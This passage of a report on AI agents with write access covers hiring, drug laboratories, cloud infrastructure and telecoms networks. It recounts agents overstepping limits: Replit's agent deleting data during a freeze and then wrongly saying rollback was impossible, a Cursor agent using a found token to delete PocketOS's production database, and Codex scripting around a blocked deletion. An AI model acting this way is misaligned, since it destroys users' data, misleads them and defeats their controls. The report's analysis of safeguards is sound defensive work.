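Those rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in May 2026 to delay them until 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). One reason was that the technical standards companies could follow to show compliance weren't ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. Applicants won't have the AI Act's protections until the rules apply, though EU data protection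 law already restricts decisions made solely by software.

### Payroll, leave and accounts

Once someone is hired, a wrong change to their records can affect their pay, leave or access to the company's systems. Suppose an agent updates leave records after a policy change and marks 200 employees on paid leave as unpaid. If each earns $4,000 a month, the company withholds $800,000 on the next payday. Despite the large sum, this is easier to correct than a few wrong rejections, because the employees will notice at once and the company can work out exactly what it owes each of them and pay it within days. It may also have to cover late fees for people who missed a bill.

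Mistakes in employees' favour can last longer. If the agent adds $40 a month to the pay of 3,000 people, few may report it. After six months, the company has overpaid $720,000 and has to ask each person for $240 back.

Many companies also connect their personnel database to payroll and login systems. Marking the wrong person as having left could stop their pay and lock them out on the same day. Failing to record a real departure is harder to notice, since the former employee has no reason to report that their account is still open.

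There seems to be no well-documented public case of an AI agent making a wrong change to a live personnel record. This is only weak evidence that such changes are rare, because employers have little reason to publish their mistakes and rejected applicants can't see their records.

| Mistake | Who is likely to notice | Can anyone correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| Message to the wrong candidate | The recipient | No, once the candidate has read it |
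| Wrong interview time | The candidate or the panel | Yes, until the employer fills the job |
| Wrong rejection | Often nobody | Yes, until the employer fills the job |
| Underpayment | The employee, on payday | Yes, though some effects of the delay may remain |
| Overpayment | Perhaps nobody for months | Yes, if employees return the money |
| Account closed by mistake | The employee, almost at once | Yes, though not any deadline missed meanwhile |
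| Leaver's account left open | Often nobody | The company can close it, but can't take back copied data |

If an employer takes a year to discover the faulty rule about employment gaps, it can still change all 2,400 applicants' statuses back in a minute. It can invite them to apply again, but most of the jobs they wanted will have gone to someone else.

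## Drug discovery laboratories

A drug laboratory has more chances than an employer to catch an agent's mistakes, because researchers test a promising drug many times before a patient takes it, while rejected job applicants rarely get a second look. The risk also depends on the agent's task. Designing a molecule only produces a file, which changes nothing in the laboratory until someone makes the molecule. An agent needs write access to edit laboratory records, order materials, run robots or prepare documents in a regulatory filing system.

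Coscientist, a system built on GPT-4, planned chemical reactions and ran them on laboratory robots in 2023. Large drug companies have since adopted agents. AstraZeneca has given its scientists one that coordinates the company's own tools for designing molecules and planning how to make them. Anthropic has supplied Claude to more than 30,000 employees of Bristol Myers Squibb, and Merck has committed up to $1 billion to Google Cloud, according to R&D World's *Benchling bets lab automation can ground AI co-scientists in the physical world*. The size of these deals shows that the companies are interested, but it doesn't show whether their agents can change anything in a laboratory.

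### Designing a molecule

In November 2026, OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports evidence that some of the proteins bound to each of five targets, the first thing many drugs have to do. GPT-6.2 designed the proteins' shapes, and specialised models then supplied the sequences and helped choose which to test, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9%) bound. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported 19%, but nobody tested the two side by side. GPT-6 did better at rewriting parts of existing proteins, with 128 of 182 redesigned nanobodies, a small type of antibody, binding to their targets.

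A laboratory that expects nine in ten protein designs to fail is well prepared for a bad one. It discovers the failure when it tests the protein, and it loses the money spent on making and testing it.

Anthropic ran a similar project, which Shanehsazzadeh (2026) describes in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*. People chose the targets, set the budget and time limit, and ordered the proteins. Claude made every design decision in between, and 354 of the 1,320 designs with usable results bound to their targets. The laboratories made each protein exactly as Claude delivered it, so the people placing the orders approved the purchase without vetting individual designs. Skipping that vetting makes sense in a test of Claude's ability, but this kind of approval wouldn't work as a safety check.

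The operator also gave Claude full connectors to Gmail, Slack and Google Drive, and up to $50,000 per campaign to spend on computing. With this access, an agent whose only task is to design molecules can also send emails or waste money.

### GPT-5 and Ginkgo's robots

OpenAI's work with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks went beyond design. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe how they connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston. The goal was to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with an extract from broken-up cells instead of living ones. They worked in a closed loop, meaning that the results of each round of experiments shaped the next:

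1. GPT-5 designed plates with 384 tiny wells. Each plate tested 78 recipes, four times each, alongside standards and controls.
2. A program checked that the reagents were available and that the volumes and layout followed the rules. The team had GPT-5 produce twice as many designs as it needed because some failed this check.
3. The team selected from the designs that passed. In the early rounds, another language model scored them in the role of a senior scientist. Later the team chose at random, and in the last round it graded GPT-5's reasoning against criteria written by experts.
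4. Ginkgo's software turned the designs into instructions for the robots, using protocols that staff had written. Staff also prepared and loaded the materials.
5. The robots mixed the ingredients, usually left them for 20 hours at 30°C, and measured how brightly each well glowed. The test protein is fluorescent, so a brighter well contained more of it.
6. Software sent the results back to GPT-5, which analysed them, wrote notebook entries and designed the next round.

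The team ran six rounds over six months, and people made substantial changes along the way.

| Round | Plates | What people changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | Adjusted solutions so that the robots could dispense them accurately |
| 1 | 32 | Gave GPT-5 the first results |
| 2 | 64 | Began adding reagents that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | Improved the cell extract and DNA; gave GPT-5 a computer, internet access and a paper on the cheapest known recipe |
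| 4 | 62 | Little |
| 5 | 128 | Introduced the experts' criteria for choosing designs |

The cost of the protein fell to $422 a gram, 40% below the previous record of $698. Michael Jewett, whose Stanford laboratory held that record, told Scientific American that the result was "a pretty big deal".

GPT-5 wasn't responsible for the whole saving. The cost per litre of mixture fell from $1,676 to about $1,283, and the paper's figures imply that over 80% of this drop came from using less cell extract and DNA. The standard reaction contained fixed amounts of both, so GPT-5 doesn't seem to have chosen those amounts. The rest of the saving per gram came from a 27% higher yield, which may partly reflect staff improvements to the same two ingredients.

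A program checked whether each plate could run, while people kept control of the robot protocols and the purchases. GPT-5 proposed more than 20 new reagents, and staff bought the ones they could find for sale. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the project needed human oversight for improving protocols and handling reagents.

Smith and colleagues found serious design flaws in two of the 480 plates, both after the robots had run them. In one, GPT-5 tried to change the required volume of a buffer solution to make room for other reagents, and the wells ended up too full. The program hadn't checked for this, so staff added a rule. In the other, GPT-5 made a mistake converting nanolitres to microlitres, so every well contained only two sugars and produced no protein.

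Two in 480 is a low rate, but it includes only the flaws people noticed. A plate that makes no protein is easy to spot, but if GPT-5 had mistakenly halved one ingredient, the plate would have produced believable numbers, and GPT-5 would have used them to design the next round.

The team also learned little about whether a second model can judge designs in advance. Some of the best recipes came from designs that the model playing the senior scientist had scored poorly, and costs kept falling in the rounds without scoring.

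### Other laboratories and other steps

Google keeps people more closely involved. In October 2026, Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* described agents that design molecules, test them with laboratory robots and learn from the results. 张 (2026) reports in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* that Google's software keeps a digital copy of the workbench, including the robot arm's position, the liquid in each well and the supply of pipette tips. Before sending a command, the software checks for problems such as a collision or a pipette drawing up air. Scientists still review the molecules and protocols and supervise the robot.

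That digital copy is also an inventory that the system updates itself. If the inventory lists the wrong reagent in a well, a harmful command could pass every check.

A correct set of instructions doesn't guarantee a finished experiment. AutoLabs, a research system that writes robot protocols, has a language model check each protocol against a checklist before the robot receives it. R&D World reported that instructions from the system's final version loaded successfully for four of five test experiments and usually for the fifth, but the physical robot fully carried out only two. The test covered one robot in one laboratory.

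Agents also write laboratory records. *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (Riddle, 2026) reports that GPT-5 wrote notebook entries explaining its analysis and suggesting what to try next, and that Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty called seeing the first one "the really wild moment". When GPT-5 later summarised the last three rounds, the team checked its conclusions against their own calculations. Benchling, which sells software for laboratory records, wants to connect those records to robots and to outside laboratories that run experiments for hire. An error in a record could then reach a robot or an outside laboratory as an instruction without anyone retyping it.

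Public evidence is thinnest for agents that prepare regulatory documents. Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) lists faster preparation of submissions among the uses of agents, but no drug company seems to have published a clear account of an agent doing this work or of who approves its drafts. A company can easily correct a draft before filing it, but if the agent can also submit the document, a wrong figure could reach the regulator before anyone at the company has read it.

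### What a mistake can cost

GPT-5's plate of sugar water was harmless, but the same arithmetic error could cause a fire or release a toxic gas in a laboratory that handles reactive chemicals. Anthropic's risk scores for agents' tool calls, described earlier, were much higher for moving such chemicals than for monitoring email. The danger also depends on the size of the experiment. Ginkgo's reactions had a volume of 20 microlitres, one 50,000th of a litre, so even a bad mixture would have had little material to react.

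Automated laboratories also run when nobody is in the room. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes robots that run experiments around the clock. A student at home can restart a stuck robot arm but can't smell a solvent leak or clean up a spill.

Some mistakes destroy samples that nobody can replace. A laboratory can buy more sugar, but it may have only one small piece of a patient's tumour. If a robot mixes that tissue with the wrong chemical, restoring files from a backup won't recover the sample.

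Wrong records can do more damage than a ruined plate because people keep relying on them. *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, 2026) describes an AI chemistry agent that was checking whether a molecule had a known side effect involving the liver or bile. The agent made a small error and continued. If such a wrong answer enters the project's records, chemists could spend months modifying a molecule they should have dropped.

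An agent can make a laboratory's records misleading without writing anything false. For example, it could write a valid program that uses the same pipette tip for a sample containing DNA and then for a control that should contain none. The tip would carry DNA into the control and invalidate the comparison, but the database would still show a completed experiment with a full set of measurements.

Good controls can catch misleading results early. In one of Google's experiments, the agent seemed to have found a better molecule for recognising the protein myoglobin. After the system added controls, the results showed that the molecule did not recognise its target. The agent changed its design rules, and the next round went better. In Anthropic's project, two outside laboratories tested most of the proteins without seeing each other's data, so an error at one could show up as a disagreement between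 their results.

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) suggests that scientists should choose the experiments while AI maintains a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it. This keeps people in charge of the robots and the budget, but gives the AI write access to the evidence people use to choose experiments. The record would need protection, such as storing the original measurements where the AI can't edit them.

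### Tests between a candidate and a patient

Researchers repeat early experiments, test a candidate in cells and animals, and then run several stages of human trials. A molecule that looks good only because of an agent's mistake will probably fail at one of these steps. Drug Target Review's *Fixing failed drugs* gives one researcher's estimate that about 56% of drug candidates fail because of safety problems. That figure shows that the tests stop many candidates that earlier work supported, but not how well they would catch an agent's errors. Zitnik points out that each test in biomedicine is slow, costly and only partly informative, so a company may find the mistake long after the agent made it.

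Follow-up tests are much better at catching false positives than false negatives. Suppose a laboratory screens 10,000 compounds, of which 50 work, and an agent shifts the results by one row so that each compound gets its neighbour's result. The researchers pick 50 compounds to test again, and almost none of them work. They will probably suspect the data and find the error within weeks. But if the agent mislabels only five of the 50 working compounds as inactive, the other 45 behave as expected and nobody has a reason to look for the missing five, one of which could have become a useful drug.

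Later tests also offer less protection when the mistake is in the safety evidence. Researchers use animal studies to choose the first dose for human volunteers. If an agent records the highest safe dose in animals as 50 milligrams per kilogram instead of 5, the first volunteers could receive ten times the intended dose unless someone checks the original data. Even though an agent that drafts a summary of those studies doesn't operate lab robots, it therefore needs closer review than one that proposes new molecules.

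### Recommendations from an X-ray facility

Some of the most detailed advice on agents that control scientific instruments comes from outside drug research. In September 2026, staff at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray research facility at Argonne National Laboratory, published *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin et al., 2026), based on their own agents. They recommend treating an agent as an operator who can make mistakes, and not relying on it to keep anyone safe.

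They recommend that a person confirm any consequential or irreversible instrument action, and any operation that changes data on the host computer, before it happens. Limits on movement, speed and exposure should be built into the equipment or its control software, which should reject an unsafe request before it reaches the hardware. A gateway between the agent and the instruments can make everything read-only by default and allow writes only to the controls a particular job needs.

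Du and colleagues also want a shared lock for every program that can change an instrument. While an agent holds the lock, the instrument should refuse or queue commands from anyone else, though a human operator must be able to take control at once. Without it, a scientist could move a sample while the agent is measuring it, even if both have permission to use the machine.

Logs should record who made each request, which tool and settings they used, what happened, and whether an operator intervened. New tools and instructions for the agent should be reviewed before release, and staff should be able to restore earlier versions. Lessons the agent proposes to remember should be subject to the same review and rollback, so that one mistaken conclusion doesn't affect every later experiment.

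If an agent gets no reply to a command, the instrument may still have carried it out. Du and colleagues also advise checking what happened before sending the command again. In a drug laboratory, this could prevent a robot from adding the same reagent twice.

However, the facility isn't a drug laboratory, and one of its rules needs adapting. Nearly every useful step in a drug experiment is irreversible in a small way, because mixed liquids can't be unmixed. Ginkgo's robots ran about 150,000 test reactions in the six rounds. Approving each reaction would have required more than 800 decisions a day, compared with fewer than three for approving each of the 480 plates.

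## Cloud infrastructure

An agent in the cloud needs only a credential to act, while agents in a drug laboratory still depend on staff to load materials and fix robots. Cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google rent out servers, databases and storage, which customers create, change and delete by sending commands over the internet. An agent that can send those commands can take a business offline. Between July 2025 and April 2026, coding agents deleted three live databases whose owners publicly described the incidents. A fourth incident, at Amazon, is harder to reconstruct because the company disputes the press account.

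### Which agents act and which diagnose

AWS, Microsoft and Google each sell an operations agent that investigates faults in a customer's systems. When AWS released its DevOps Agent to all customers in spring 2026, the agent mainly diagnosed problems. InfoQ (2026) reported that it automatically starts investigating as soon as an alarm goes off. On 25 August, AWS added the ability to make changes, which customers have to turn on, according to AWS's *What's new*.

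Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, tested the new feature that week. Takayama first broke a demonstration system by removing a firewall rule that let an application reach its database. The agent found the cause and wrote a repair plan, but couldn't carry it out because the operation wasn't on AWS's list of supported actions. The second fault was a missing network route. This time the agent asked for approval, Takayama gave it, and the agent restored the system by adding the route.

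The customer gives the AWS agent a role that sets the upper limit on what it can do. AWS's ready-made role allows nearly everything except managing accounts and identities. For each approved action, the agent receives a temporary credential that works only for that operation on that resource. AWS also blocks the agent from deleting servers, databases or storage, even if the role allows the deletion and a person has approved it, because AWS wants customers to delete these with their own credentials. By December, AWS had renamed the product Ops Agent. It can now run a repair plan one stage at a time and roll changes back, according to AWS's *Document history*.

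Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent can act without approval, but by default it proposes a change, such as restarting a service, and waits for an answer. Microsoft had deployed more than 1,300 of these agents on its own services when it released the product. It recommends watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then letting it act alone on the kinds that staff always approve. A team may see few proposals in that time. If it rightly approves 20 in a row, it can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 14% of such proposals are wrong.

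Microsoft's defaults are cautious except for scheduled tasks, which are set to run without approval. A global limit still keeps these tasks in review mode until the customer raises it. Someone who raises the limit for one trusted task could therefore unintentionally let later scheduled tasks run without approval. The agent can also work in a customer's AWS and Google accounts, and its Google connections start with read access.

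Google Cloud promises that its *Gemini Cloud Assist* agent acts only with the user's explicit authorisation. It says the agent has the user's permissions in chat, while background tasks run under a separate account. A directory entry for the *Gemini Cloud Assist* MCP server lists a tool that can create, update or delete cloud resources once the customer enables it.

Coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor have fewer fixed limits. They can run commands on a developer's computer, including cloud providers' command-line tools, and can use any credentials they find there.

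| Agent | What it can do without approval | What it can do with approval |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Ops Agent | Investigate | Make supported changes, but not delete resources |
| Azure SRE Agent | Investigate, and make changes if the customer allows it | Make changes within its permissions |
| Gemini Cloud Assist | Investigate, in a limited preview | Create, update or delete resources |
| Coding agent with a cloud credential | Depends on the user's settings | Anything the credential allows |

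### How one command deletes so much

Deleting a cloud database can take a single request containing the database's ID, a string of letters and numbers. The ID may not show whether the database holds test data or a company's only customer records.

One command can delete many cloud resources at once. Terraform, a widely used tool for managing cloud systems, works from a written description of the servers, networks and databases someone wants. It compares the description with a state file, its record of what it has already built. The command `terraform apply` creates or changes whatever is needed to match the description, and `terraform destroy` deletes everything recorded in the state file.

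`terraform destroy` removes everything listed in a state file, which the command doesn't name. The same command could remove five test servers or a business's entire network, servers and database. A person who approves it without checking the file can't tell which will happen.

Some providers delete a database's automatic backups along with the database. This is convenient for a customer who no longer needs either, but it leaves no automatic backup to restore if the deletion was a mistake.

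Many tools warn the user before deleting data, but their designers assumed the user would be a person. Prisma, which makes database software, points out that when a tool blocks a dangerous command, its error message often names the option that forces the command through. An agent trying to finish its task can add that option. In one case Prisma cites, a request involving one database field ended with 87 deleted tables because a settings file pointed to the production database.

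### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing Replit's coding agent by building an app with it. He had declared a "code and action freeze", during which nothing was supposed to change. The agent still ran commands that deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, Fortune reported. It later wrote that it had acted without permission after some queries returned no results.

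heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Replit used the same database for previewing, testing and running an app, so an agent building the app could already change its live data without finding a special credential. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised a planning-only mode afterwards, which suggests the freeze had been only an instruction.

The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. He tried anyway, and the rollback worked, according to his posts on LatestLY. Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, already said that rollbacks covered database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could easily recover. He still lost around 100 hours of work. The app was a demo, according to heise online, so the deletion probably affected few other people.

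Replit now gives each published app its own production database, and the agent edits a separate development copy. However, when the user publishes the app, Replit copies any changes the agent made to the database's structure into production. If the agent deleted a column during development, publishing could therefore delete it from the production database too.

### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, written under the name alexeyondata, he describes using Claude Code to move a new website to AWS. To save $5 to $10 a month, he added the site to the Terraform setup that ran his course platform, although Claude Code had recommended keeping the two separate.

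Grigorev had recently changed laptops and left the state file on the old one. Terraform had no record of the existing systems, so it started building everything again. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalls that the plan listed about a hundred new resources when he expected five or six. Claude Code was already carrying out the plan because he had turned off its permission checks.

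Grigorev stopped the agent and told it to delete only the duplicates and leave production alone. Meanwhile, he copied an archive containing the old state file to the new laptop, and the agent unpacked it into the working folder. The agent then suggested `terraform destroy` as a simpler way to remove the duplicates. Grigorev let it go ahead, unaware that the state file now described the live platform. At about 11 pm on 26 February, the command deleted the platform's database, backups, network and servers.

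The database held two and a half years of students' work, including 1,943,200 rows in one table. Grigorev could see that AWS had made a backup at 2 am that day, but couldn't open it. To get a quick response from AWS support, he had to buy a plan that added about 10% to his AWS bill. Support found a copy he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data*, a machine-written database entry, reports the loss but not the recovery.

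Asking Grigorev for approval didn't prevent the deletion, because he misunderstood what he was approving. A list of everything the command would delete might have helped, since an unexpectedly long list had alerted him to the earlier mistake. Terraform normally shows such a list and asks for confirmation, but his timeline describes an "auto-approve" command, which skips the confirmation.

### PocketOS, April 2026

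PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment when it found that a credential didn't match. The company's founder, Jer Crane, posting as lifeof_jer, said the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at the cloud provider Railway.

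The agent needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also be used to delete storage volumes. The agent sent one `volumeDelete` request, which deleted the volume that held PocketOS's production database. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that a model generates such text from patterns in its training and the conversation, so the explanation isn't reliable evidence of why the agent acted. However, the published command identifies the volume only by its ID, which is consistent with the agent's explanation.

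Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its website, but immediately carried out deletions requested by programs. Abdelwahab confirms this on Railway's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and says the company has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. Even a one-hour delay might have been enough, because Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes.

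Crane says that every Railway token had full power over an account. Railway's Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one project or environment, but admits that the setup process didn't make the choice clear. Most of these options limit where a token works rather than what it can do there, so a token for managing the live site's domains might still have been able to delete the live database.

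The next morning, when people arrived to collect rental cars, PocketOS's customers had no record of the bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped customers reconstruct the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the missing data.

After an AI agent deleted PocketOS's database, the company's backups appeared unavailable on Railway's website. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reproduces Crane's 27 April post announcing that the data had been recovered. Abdelwahab says that PocketOS got all its data back and that Railway keeps separate off-site backups for disasters.

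Several accounts still describe a permanent loss. Techzine reported that PocketOS couldn't fully recover the past few months of data, and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* lists "significant data loss". Jarmak's example of a nine-second deletion with unrecoverable backups, described earlier, appears to be the same incident. Crane's first post was understandable given what Railway had told him, but PocketOS ended up with several days of disruption rather than the loss of three months of records.

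### Amazon's disputed outages

The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, that Kiro had caused the December outage at AWS. Amazon published a rebuttal. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* describes the newspaper's account in detail.

| Question | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What was the disruption? | A 13-hour interruption to a customer-facing system | A brief interruption to one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions |
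| What did Kiro do? | It chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | The involvement of AI tools was a coincidence |
| What permissions did it have? | The same as the engineer, with no second person's approval | A misconfigured role gave the engineer broader permissions than expected |
| Was there a second AWS incident? | Yes, involving another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer | No |

According to both accounts, service was interrupted in December while an engineer was using an AI tool, and the tool could make changes it shouldn't have been able to make alone. Amazon's later requirement for peer review fits the newspaper's report that nobody else had to approve the change. The accounts differ on whether Kiro's choice or the engineer's permissions caused the outage.

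Amazon doesn't say in its statement how long the interruption lasted or whether Kiro deleted an environment, but it does provide evidence that the effects were small. Customers use Cost Explorer to see what they spend on AWS and don't need it to run their websites. Amazon also says no customer contacted the company about the interruption. Neither account mentions any lost data.

The disagreement about a second incident may be partly about what counts as AWS. An Amazon spokesperson told GeekWire that the incident happened elsewhere in Amazon. If so, the newspaper was wrong about where it happened, but Amazon's employees could still have been right that an AI tool was involved.

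The dispute over the March 2026 outages of Amazon's shopping site, described earlier, is similar. Nolan (2026) reports in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* that both CNBC and the Financial Times saw the internal documents that originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents".

Amazon says that only the outdated-wiki incident involved an AI tool, and that none of the incidents involved AI-written code or AWS. It also denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI. Amazon calls the cause of the wiki incident "unrelated to AI" and blames systems that let the engineer's error spread too far. But if the engineer acted on the tool's bad advice, the tool contributed to the error, even if better systems would have contained it.

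The retail outages provide little evidence about agents with write access, whichever account is right. An "AI-assisted change" could be code that an engineer requested, read and deployed, and in Amazon's account the AI only gave advice.

### What would have stopped each incident

No attacker was involved in the three deletions or, as far as either account shows, in the Kiro outage. Before each deletion, the user had given the agent instructions that should have prevented it. Lemkin had declared a freeze, Grigorev had told his agent to leave production alone, and PocketOS's project rules prohibited destructive commands the user hadn't requested.

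| Incident | Safeguard that didn't prevent it | What would probably have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | An instruction to freeze changes | A separate production database |
| Kiro | Kiro's default request for approval, if it was on | A narrower role or a colleague's review |
| DataTalks.Club | An instruction to protect production, and Grigorev's approval | Deletion protection on the database, or a separate Terraform setup |
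| PocketOS | Rules in the prompt, and a staging environment | A token that couldn't delete volumes |

A more capable model would not necessarily have helped. PocketOS was using Anthropic's best model at the time, and Claude Code gave Grigorev good advice about keeping the systems separate before it helped delete them. Blocking particular commands may not work either. Grigorev told Rootly that one developer had blocked a deletion command, but OpenAI's Codex wrote a Python script that deleted the files anyway.

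Separating test systems from production would have helped in all three deletions, but the credentials have to be separate too. PocketOS had a staging environment, and its agent was working there when it found a token that gave it access to production.

All three owners recovered their databases, but only from copies that the agent or the provider's website had indicated were gone. Grigorev and Crane also had to wait for their providers to restore the data. Three public cases are too few to show how often cloud customers get their data back, and owners who never recover theirs may have less reason to publish a detailed account.

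AWS's ban on deletions would have stopped a command like Grigorev's, but it applies only to AWS's own Ops Agent. Grigorev's coding agent used his AWS access, so AWS carried out the deletion as if he had requested it. Railway has a similar gap. Abdelwahab argues that an agent connected through Railway's MCP server can't "go rogue" because it has a fixed set of tools. PocketOS's agent bypassed any such restrictions by sending a request directly to Railway with a token it had found. A company that buys a restricted operations agent therefore still has to find and remove the powerful credentials that its coding agents can reach.

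## Telecommunications networks

A mistake in a telecoms network can leave millions of people without phone service, including anyone trying to call an ambulance, whereas a mistake in a cloud account mostly affects one business and its customers. Throughout the day, network operators change routes (the paths data takes through the network) and radio settings, such as a mast's power or the point at which it hands a moving phone to the next mast. They also install new software on their equipment and update customer accounts, for example to activate a SIM card.

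The number of customers a wrong change can affect varies widely. A wrong account entry may disconnect one customer, and a wrong radio setting may spoil reception around one mast. A wrong route in the core, which carries traffic for the whole network, can disconnect every customer.

### Levels of autonomy

TM Forum, a telecoms industry association, rates network autonomy on a scale from 0 to 5. An early version appears in TM Forum's *Autonomous Networks* (2019).

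| Level | Who does the work |
|---|---|
| 0 | People do everything by hand |
| 1 | Software carries out repetitive steps that staff have set up |
| 2 | Software runs some tasks from start to finish under fixed conditions |
| 3 | Software helps people make decisions, and people oversee it |
| 4 | Software makes the decisions in selected scenarios |
| 5 | Software makes the decisions in all scenarios |

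As Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026) points out, level 4 applies to a particular job rather than a whole network. An operator can therefore claim level 4 for relieving overloaded masts while its engineers still change core routes by hand.

More operators now claim level 4 in specific parts of their networks, according to a March 2026 TM Forum report quoted in Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*. In November 2025, TM Forum presented 37 certifications for progress towards that level. But in a survey for IBM's *Navigating autonomous networks*, only 6% of operators rated themselves at level 4, and 22% expected to reach it within three years. The findings are compatible because the survey asked about each operator's overall level, while a certification can cover a single job.

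The scale measures how much a system does without human involvement, not how much damage a mistake could do. A level 4 system that tunes five masts may be safer than a level 1 script that edits core routers. To judge the risk of a system claimed to be level 4, a regulator also needs to know its job and permissions.

### Agents in live networks

Most telecoms agents still advise people. Pearce (2026) reports in *Autonomous networks are one thing* that operators use agents to analyse data, identify faults and recommend actions, and that letting agents act on their own is a longer-term aim.

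Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian agent already makes some network changes on its own. It uses Google's Gemini 2.0 language model to look for problems in the radio access network (RAN), the part of a mobile network that connects phones to masts. It can recommend a correction or make one itself by reallocating resources or changing settings, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud partner on “RAN Guardian” AI agent*. IoT M2M Council's *Google adds agentic AI to Deutsche Telekom network* reports that during one event the agent adjusted the only five sites with peak loads, and that the company is extending it to the Czech Republic and Croatia.

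Deutsche Telekom says that RAN Guardian triggered over 100 corrections by itself in its first month in Germany, and that managing a major event now takes around a minute instead of hours. That is only three or four corrections a day, and the company doesn't say in its announcement how many made reception worse. Even if none of 100 corrections did, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3% of such corrections do harm.

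Deutsche Telekom has also developed MINDR, a multi-agent system that diagnoses and repairs faults across the whole network. TelecomTV's *DT, Google Cloud expand agentic AI collaboration with MINDR* reported that the company planned to deploy it later in 2026. According to a Deutsche Telekom factsheet (2026), several agents assess a suspected cause together to reduce false alarms. However, if they all run on the same model, they may all make the same mistake.

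Deutsche Telekom is keeping human approval for critical changes as it expands its use of agents, according to *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* (Tomás, 2026). Its RAN Guardian agent therefore acts alone on some radio problems, while people approve the changes the company considers most dangerous. The safety of this arrangement depends on classifying changes correctly, which Rogers and Optus both failed to do before the outages described below.

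Ericsson, a network equipment maker, has published a design that goes further. *Ericsson makes AI agents core to its OSS/BSS stack* (de Looper, 2026) describes a layer of agents that would turn a single stated goal into changes to customer services, prices and the network. This is a blueprint rather than evidence of a live deployment, and an operator could presumably still require approval for some of the changes. But if the agents misinterpreted the goal, they could introduce errors into both customers' bills and the network at once.

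### Older automatic control

Networks adjusted themselves long before language models existed. If a digger cuts a cable, routers exchange messages under fixed rules and find another path, often within seconds. Operators also use conventional programs that adjust a few mast settings within fixed ranges.

A language-model agent can also read an engineer's notes, compare them with alarms from several systems and choose a remedy that nobody programmed. This could help with unfamiliar faults, but the agent is harder to test than a fixed program.

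Operators often call both kinds of software AI. The Finnish operator Elisa, for example, says AI automation has cut its network incidents by over 80% (Tomás, 2026, *Elisa says AI automation has cut network incidents by over 80%*). That figure is evidence for the benefits of automation in general, but doesn't show what language-model agents contributed.

### One repair, step by step

Suppose a concert overloads a mast. An agent might deal with it as follows:

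1. **Detect the fault.** Mast A has 1,200 phones but room for only 1,000, and calls are dropping.
2. **Choose a change.** The agent proposes a new setting that would move 200 phones to mast B.
3. **Test it.** Software tries the change on a simulated copy of the network, in which mast B has 600 phones and room for 800. The simulation predicts that both masts will cope.
4. **Apply it.** The control system changes the setting on mast A.
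5. **Check the result.** The agent looks at whether fewer calls are dropping.
6. **Revert if necessary.** If the problem is worse, the control system restores the old setting.

The error can spread if the simulated copy is out of date. If mast B really has 750 phones, the change brings it to 950, which is 150 too many. An agent that checks only mast A will detect fewer dropped calls and report success. Another agent may then detect the overload at mast B and move phones back to mast A or on to mast C. Both agents stay within their permissions, but the overload shifts around the city. Restoring mast A's old setting wouldn't undo the second agent's changes.

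A shared lock, like the one Du and colleagues recommend for scientific instruments, would stop two agents from adjusting neighbouring masts at the same time. The operator could also try a new setting on a few masts before using it on thousands. Such small trials work less well in the core network, because routers pass routing information to one another, and a mistake on a few of them can reach the rest before anyone has checked the result.

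### Rogers, July 2022

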